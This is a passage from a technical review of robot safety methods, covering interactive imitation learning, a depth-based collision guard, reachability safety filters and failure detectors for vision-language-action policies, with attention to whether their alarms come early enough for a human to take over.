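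Five students with driving licences took part in the MetaDrive experiment. The table shows the results after 10,000 steps of training.

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 3,800 | 36% |

The human drivers succeeded in 95% of drives. When a network replaced the human, PPL succeeded in 81% with the preference loss and 42% without it, so most of its advantage came from spreading the corrections. PPL also led in two simulated manipulation tasks. After 2,000 steps, it wiped a table successfully in 80% of attempts, compared with 58% for PVP after 4,000. It fitted a nut onto a peg in 51% of attempts, compared with 35% for PVP.

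A human still has to watch throughout, because PPL gets no correction to spread if the supervisor looks away. The 2,900 steps in the table include only those in which the human drove, and someone was checking the forecasts during the other 7,100. The display may make watching easier, but the paper counts human actions and doesn't measure mental effort.

A computer could check the predicted path for violations. In the experiments with a network expert, the expert took over whenever the predicted path included a crash or left the road, or the car was too slow. If the same check decided when to switch to a human, it could flag a case where all five policies agree on driving into a parked lorry, because it depends on where the car is predicted to go rather than on whether the policies agree. Cai and colleagues used the check only to simulate a supervisor.

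Such a rule needs a model of how the robot moves and of what surrounds it. In most of the experiments, the forecast came from running the simulator ahead, which is impossible on a real road. A simpler version, which uses a basic model of the car's motion and treats all other traffic as stationary, did almost as well, with a success rate of 78%. But it cannot predict that another car is about to turn across the robot's path, as at step B in the earlier MetaDrive example.

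A one-second forecast is also too short for the car in the lorry example. At 20 metres per second, it covers 20 metres, but the car needs 33 metres to stop. By the time the lorry appeared in the predicted path, the car could avoid a collision only by swerving.

### A guard that measures distance

Some collisions can be predicted without any learning, because a depth camera can measure the distance to a wall. Pham and colleagues found that depth predicted collisions in VLN-SAFE better than the agents' own scores did, and they built a guard that uses it. The guard checks every forward step an agent proposes and can block it for either of two reasons.

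- The depth veto blocks a step that would end with less than 5 centimetres between the agent's body and the nearest visible surface.
- The stall veto blocks a step if the agent has already tried to move forward from the same position, in nearly the same direction, and moved less than 1 centimetre.

After a veto, the guard searches for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees either way, that leaves two clear steps ahead. It turns the agent, moves it forward one step and returns control to the policy. If no direction is clear enough, it turns the agent towards the most open one and leaves the next decision to the policy.

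When obstacles blocked the agents completely, the guard reduced the number of steps that ended in a collision by 62% to 98%, depending on the agent. Success rates rose by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, mainly because agents no longer got stuck. When agents could slide along walls, these collisions fell by 58% to 88% and success rates hardly changed.

The number of separate collisions fell much less than the number of collision steps, and for some agents it rose. An agent that pushes against a wall for 50 steps has 50 collision steps but only one collision. With the guard, OmniNav's collision steps fell from 18.7 to 7.1 per attempt, while its separate collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.3. Most of these collisions came close together, because the guard broke long pushes into short contacts. The 62% to 98% reduction in collision steps therefore overstates how often the guard prevented contact.

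Tests with one veto at a time support this. The agent ETP-R1 reached its goal without any contact in 29.1% of attempts with no guard, and the stall veto alone did not change that rate. The depth veto alone raised it to 39.2%. The stall veto can act only after a first blocked step, so all of the improvement came from measuring distance.

Between 49% and 62% of the remaining collision steps happened when the guard was moving an agent away from an obstacle and the agent hit a boundary that the depth images didn't show. Most of the others were steps that the policy proposed and the depth check wrongly classified as clear. When the researchers gave the guard the simulator's floor map, ETP-R1's share of successes without contact rose to 61.3%, so better perception would help a great deal.

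The guard is designed to allow some collisions so that it doesn't trap the agent. After three depth vetoes in a row, or twelve in one attempt, it lets further flagged steps through. For this reason, and because depth can miss boundaries, Pham and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They haven't tested the guard on a physical robot.

The guard needs depth images from all around the robot, an accurate record of the robot's position and a way to intercept commands, but it doesn't need recorded failures. It doesn't teach the robot anything, because the policy stays the same and may output the same step next time. In robot-gated learning, the robot could call a human when the depth check vetoes a step, and the human's action would provide the missing label, but nobody has tested that combination.

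A robot also can't judge from distance alone how harmful a collision would be. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, use a camera and a laser scanner to estimate the mass and speed of each object or person, and calculate the kinetic energy of a possible impact as ½mv². They also score the danger from falling objects, heat and the kind of contact. Their filter predicts each object's path five seconds ahead, so it can react to a running child as well as to a wall. But it relies on rough guesses of mass and assumes that each object keeps its current velocity, and they demonstrate it in only one simulated restaurant.

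### States that lead unavoidably to failure

Pham and colleagues' guard checks one forward step at a time, which can be enough in a simulator where the agent stops instantly. A fast car has to brake long before it is close to anything. Safety filters based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identify the states from which no action can prevent a failure any more. They calculate a value V for every state:

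$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where ℓ(s) is the current safety margin, which is negative once a failure has happened, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as well as possible. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

In the earlier example of the car and the stopped lorry, the car has no room to swerve and needs 33 metres to stop. When the lorry is 40 metres away, the margin is 40 metres, but full braking would leave 7, so V is 7. At 25 metres, the margin is still positive, but V is negative because the car can no longer stop in time. A safety filter lets the policy drive while V is positive and switches to the safest available action just before V reaches zero.

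Engineers traditionally wrote down the margin and the laws of motion by hand, which is hardly possible for a failure like spilling sweets from a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both from data. A world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how these numbers change after each action. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed provides the margin. The computer then estimates V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything while it learns to avoid spills.

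The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy running alone. On a real robot arm, it let people move and lift an open bag of Skittles by remote control but corrected movements that would have spilled the candy.

In principle, V stays valid as a robot learns, because it depends on the best possible actions and not on the current policy, as long as the robot and its surroundings still respond to actions in the same way. The risk estimates in ThriftyDAgger and SEVI can become outdated when the policy changes, because they depend on what it will do next. But V is a poor signal for calling a human, because it reaches zero at the last moment when a perfect response could still help. In the lorry example, that is 30 metres too late for a human who first has to look up. An engineer would have to make the robot ask for help at a much higher value of V or, as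 Nakamura and colleagues do, let a computed safety policy take over.

The method needs varied recordings of what happens after safe and unsafe actions, and labelled examples of failure. The simplest test had a simulated car avoid one obstacle, and the researchers used 2,000 drives with random actions and took the labels from the simulator. They also limited each imagined drive to 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. Even a perfect solution would protect the robot only from failures that the world model and the classifier represent correctly. Shithil and Liu warn that a model trained on few unsafe examples may predict overly favourable outcomes in unfamiliar situations, so the filter accepts dangerous actions.

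*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this by treating unreliable predictions as failures. Its filter overrides an action if the model's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold or if the value of the next state is too low. Uncertain steps get a negative margin in the value calculation, which therefore also rules out states from which the robot could no longer avoid such steps. A related filter, AnySafe (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), adapts to different safety constraints while the robot is running.

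The uncertainty again comes from disagreement, but here the disagreement is between predictions of what will happen rather than between proposed actions. If five driving policies all propose to continue towards the lorry, an accurate world model can still predict the crash. But this uncertainty estimate can also fail to flag a violation. If the predictions all wrongly agree that the lorry will drive off, the uncertainty is low, the value is high and the filter does not intervene.

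A limit that doesn't rely on learned predictions can cover part of this gap. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of policies to insert a surgical needle. The system returns control to the surgeon when the ensemble's uncertainty is high. A separate controller keeps the instrument within hand-placed boundaries, for example to stop it from pulling the needle out and tearing the wound. In their simulator, this controller kept the instrument within the boundaries even when the policies chose unsafe actions, and it works whether or not the policies agree. But it needs an accurate position for the instrument, and it cannot prevent damage inside the permitted area or from a hazard that nobody marked.

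## Do detectors trained on recorded failures warn in time?

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. While a VLA computes its next action, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A small second network, trained on recorded attempts labelled as successes or failures, can learn to predict from these activations whether an attempt will fail. Like AIM's score, its prediction can warn of a failure even where copies of the policy agree, as long as the recordings include similar failures.

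### How SAFE scores an attempt

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations of the policy's final layer, just before the policy converts them into an action, and condenses them into one list of numbers $e_t$ per step. In the simpler of its two versions, a small network g turns each list into a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr).$$

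Training minimises

$$L=\sum_i\Bigl[y_i\sum_t\bigl(t-s_t^{(i)}\bigr)+(1-y_i)\sum_t s_t^{(i)}\Bigr],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if attempt i failed and 0 if it succeeded. The loss pushes the score of a failed attempt towards t, the highest possible value, and the score of a successful attempt towards 0. Suppose the network outputs 0.1 at each of the first 10 steps and 0.9 at each of the next 5. The score is then 5.5. If the attempt failed, step 15 adds 9.5 to the loss, and if it succeeded, that step adds 5.5.

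The other version uses a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps. Either version adds less than a millisecond per step, much less than running a second large policy would. Conformal calibration on successful attempts sets the alarm threshold, which varies over the course of an attempt. Because the calibration uses successful attempts, it limits false alarms but not missed failures.

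Training needs only the outcome of each attempt, so nobody has to mark when one went wrong. But this makes the labels inaccurate. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that SAFE labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot but then fails to put it in a bowl, SAFE labels the successful grasp as a failure too.

### Results on new tasks

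Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) and kept some tasks out of training. In simulation, the simpler version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the training tasks and 0.78 on the new ones. On the new tasks, the best competing method reached 0.74, and the spread of ten actions drawn from a single policy reached 0.71. That spread is related to ensemble variance but needs no second policy.

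The results on a real arm were weaker. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. SAFE's AUROC fell from 0.87 on the training tasks to 0.64 on new ones, which is not far above chance.

In simulation, failed attempts at different tasks often produced similar activations, which Gu and colleagues link to the policies' usual ways of failing. The arm moved into odd positions and out of the camera's view with π0-FAST, and often froze or shook with OpenVLA. On the real arm, the activations of successes and failures overlapped, perhaps because the tasks were more varied. The signs that failures share in simulation seem to appear mostly after something has gone wrong, so a detector that relies on them may warn late.

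### Changed scenes and reworded instructions

A detector trained in a tidy laboratory may not work on a cluttered table. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds contrast sets to SAFE's data. These are attempts at the same task under changed conditions, such as an extra object on the table, a different background or a reworded instruction. The policy runs again under the new conditions, and each new attempt gets its own label. These attempts can go into the training data, the calibration data or both.

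In principle, this could stop a detector from treating clutter as a sign of failure. The paper describes the aim as matching the conditions in which the robot will work, not removing particular false cues. The data could even strengthen such a cue. OpenVLA failed in 18% of the ordinary training attempts and 44% of the changed ones, so a detector could reduce its loss by learning that a changed scene predicts failure.

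The table shows F1 scores under changed conditions, averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures that raise an alarm.

| Policy and setting | Flagging every attempt | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
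| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but with π0 on the real arm both did worse than a rule that flags every attempt. That rule gets a high F1 when failures are common, and a robot that always asks for help is of little use. But with the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, SAFE's F1 was only 0.17 and SAFECAST's 0.30. If at least half of the alarms were correct, SAFE caught about a tenth of the failures and SAFECAST about a fifth.

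Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an area under the curve, but they calculate it from the same threshold settings, and a rule that always flags failure gets 0 instead of 0.5, so their values, such as 0.38 for SAFECAST with π0 on the real arm, cannot be compared with the other AUROCs here.

### Alarms before and after the onset

An alarm must come before the onset of a failure to give a human a chance to prevent it, since a later alarm can only limit the damage. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that many common measures don't distinguish alarms before the onset from alarms after it.

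Suppose detector A raises an alarm in 9 of 10 failed attempts, but only 3 of those alarms come by the onset of the failure. Detector B raises an alarm in 7 of the 10, and 6 come by the onset. If both have the same false-alarm rate, A has the higher balanced accuracy, although B raises twice as many alarms in time.

| Measure | What it records | Does an earlier alarm improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, F1, or AUROC for whole attempts | Whether the attempt raised an alarm | No |
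| Average detection time | How much of the attempt had passed at the first alarm | Yes, wherever the onset was |
| Delay after onset | Number of steps from onset to alarm | Yes |
| Early detection rate | Share of failures with an alarm at or before the onset | Only if the alarm moves from after the onset to before it |

Gu and colleagues use average detection time. An alarm at step 100 of a 200-step attempt has a detection time of 0.5, whether the robot went wrong at step 60 or at step 120.

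The researchers also asked people to mark the time of failure in videos, and SAFE raised many alarms before those marks. With π0-FAST in simulation, it had already flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these early alarms presumably reflect a difficult scene or instruction. They could help a supervisor decide which attempts to watch, but not when to take over.

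The annotators may also have marked failures late. If the robot froze or kept missing an object, they waited a few seconds or a few tries before marking a failure. If an attempt looked plausible but ran out of time, they put the mark at the end. An alarm can therefore come before the mark but after the mistake. In two real-arm examples from Gu and colleagues, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

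### Which steps should count as failing?

Podolinsky and colleagues suspect that training on the steps after a failure teaches a detector to recognize attempts that have already failed rather than those about to fail. Their detector, VLA-TuG, therefore learns only from the steps before the failure begins. On new tasks, it scored up to 30% better than the strongest learned rival on a measure of early detection.

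VLA-TuG also sets its threshold differently. The procedure looks for thresholds h that satisfy

$$P\bigl(\text{FPR}(h)\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(h)\ge\beta\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where FPR is the share of successful attempts that raise an alarm and TPR<sub>early</sub> is the early detection rate. With α = 0.1, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, an engineer would have 95% confidence that at most 10% of successes raise an alarm and that at least 80% of failures do so by the onset.

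The targets for false alarms and misses both held in every test run in which the procedure found a suitable threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of those runs, compared with 0% to 21% for rival methods. The abstract applies the 86% to both targets, but the paper's more detailed summary mentions only false alarms, so the limit on misses may not carry over to new tasks.

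Park and colleagues make nearly the opposite choice. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, uses only the outcome of each attempt, so it has to find the onset itself. One part of its loss pushes the highest score in a failed attempt above the highest score in a successful one. Another part treats the step where the score rises most sharply as the onset. It then pushes the average score after the onset above the average before it. For example, if the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the assumed onset is the fourth step.

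This fixes SAFE's mislabelled steps without anyone having to mark the onset, and Park and colleagues report alarms close to the onsets people marked. But the loss also rewards low scores before the onset, when a warning would have to come. Hide-and-Seek may therefore be better at locating failures than preventing them.

### A detector with named features

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results so far. Its method, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each list of activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. An automatic rule names a feature after a concept, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next", if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. The detector tracks how long each named feature stays active and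 how often it switches on and off.

The names let MIND describe a problem as well as detect it. If "gripper closes next" is active but "gripper near bowl" is not, the policy is probably about to close the gripper too early. But the descriptions are not yet reliable. For the policy π0.5 in simulation, they identified the right type of failure only about a third of the time.

With π0.5, MIND caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of the successes. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. A detector that used the raw activations caught 95% of the failures, with false alarms in 6% of the successes and a median delay of 25 steps. These results come from 77 failures and 88 successes in four simulated tasks, which were the same as in training but had objects in new positions.

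The delay also depends on how Ahmed and colleagues define the onset. If the robot drops an object, the onset is usually the last drop. Otherwise, it is the step by which 90% of successful attempts have reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached. Suppose the gripper closes on empty air at step 25, and 90% of successful attempts have grasped the bowl by step 40. The onset is then step 40, so an alarm at step 50 comes 10 steps after the onset but 25 steps after the mistake.

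MIND trains on failed attempts only from the onset of failure onwards, so we would expect its alarms to come late. With OpenVLA, 7% to 21% of the alarms from one version of MIND came before the onset. The raw-activation detector raised 29% to 38% of its alarms before the onset on two of the three task groups. Ahmed and colleagues count the later alarms in MIND's favour, because they respond to actual failures. But early alarms would be more useful to a robot that needs to call a human in time, provided they were also accurate.

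Another of their experiments comes closer to testing prediction. Two simulated arms had to lift a pot, and the detector was scored only on the opening frames of each attempt. In 58 of the 91 failures, the arms grasped the pot correctly and the attempt failed after those frames. MIND's AUROC was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.65), and the raw-activation detector's was 0.60, so the opening frames gave little indication of the later failures.

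### From steps to seconds

Ahmed and colleagues also tested MIND on a physical arm, which runs at 20 steps per second. If a step in the simulator lasts as long, a delay of 10 steps is half a second. A glass that slips off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so it would already be broken by then.

The human then needs time to react. On the physical arm, the operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong. Liu and colleagues also allowed about two seconds for the operator's reaction in Sirius. If a human needs two seconds after an alarm as well, the timing looks like this:

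| Alarm | Human takes over |
|---|---|
| 25 steps after the onset | 3.25 seconds after the onset |
| 10 steps after the onset | 2.5 seconds after the onset |
| At the onset | 2 seconds after the onset |
| 40 steps before the onset | At the onset |

Both two-second figures come from operators who were already watching the robot. Someone busy with other work would probably need longer. VLA-TuG's measure counts an alarm exactly at the onset as early, but such an alarm would leave a human no time to prevent the failure. A stricter test would count only alarms that come at least 40 steps before the onset.

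A late alarm can still be useful if the robot can stop by itself. An arm that stops half a second after missing a grasp may do no harm, and a human can take over later. But a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in that half second before it starts to brake.

### The cost of recording failures

All these detectors need recorded failures. Gu and colleagues collected 390 on their real arm, and Podolinsky and colleagues annotated 3,180 attempts, most of them presumably in simulation. Recording 30 failures is safe when a robot is putting a carrot in a bowl, but not when each failure means a car hits a pedestrian. The monitors that Agia developed avoid this problem because they need no failure data.

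A careful operator makes the shortage worse by stopping failing attempts early. The physical arm's operator stopped them so quickly that only 9% to 14% of the frames in those attempts came after the onset, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. There were also few attempts on the arm. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups.

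MIND's main version had an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, and both confidence intervals included chance. The best of the versions fixed in advance reached 0.84 on the stove task, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.00. It caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, roughly when the failure began. On the cups, the best version reached 0.70, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.90.

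Ahmed and colleagues argue that the early stops limited the detector more than the number of attempts did. When they reduced the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts, the median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00. But the OpenVLA data also came from a different policy and a simulated robot rather than a real one, so the early stops may not explain the whole difference.

Early stops affect VLA-TuG less because it doesn't use the steps after the onset. An operator's takeover could serve as the onset label, since Podolinsky and colleagues define the failure time partly as the moment when a person would need to intervene. But once the operator has taken over, nobody can tell whether the robot would have recovered by itself. The method still needs someone to watch the robot while it collects the training data.

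Simulated attempts can partly make up for a shortage of real ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector entirely on simulated attempts and used real ones only to set its threshold. On the real arm, its F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a detector that used only the smaller set of real attempts.

### Violations in successful attempts

These detectors learn to predict task failure, so, like ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, they can learn to give a violation a low score if the attempt succeeds. SAFE's loss pushes the score towards 0 at every step of a successful attempt, including the step with the violation. If the score is still high at that step and the attempt is in the calibration data, the high score can raise the alarm threshold for later attempts.

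Gu and colleagues had people mark failure times only in failed attempts, and they acknowledge that successful ones may also show subtle signs of failure. The other detectors in this section also separate attempts by task outcome, so their results don't measure how well they catch violations in successful attempts. In VLN-SAFE, Pham and colleagues recorded contact in successful attempts, but they tested navigation agents' own scores and depth images, not a detector trained on activations.

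The same kind of network could learn from violations if its training labels recorded them whether or not the task succeeded, as SEVI's labels do.
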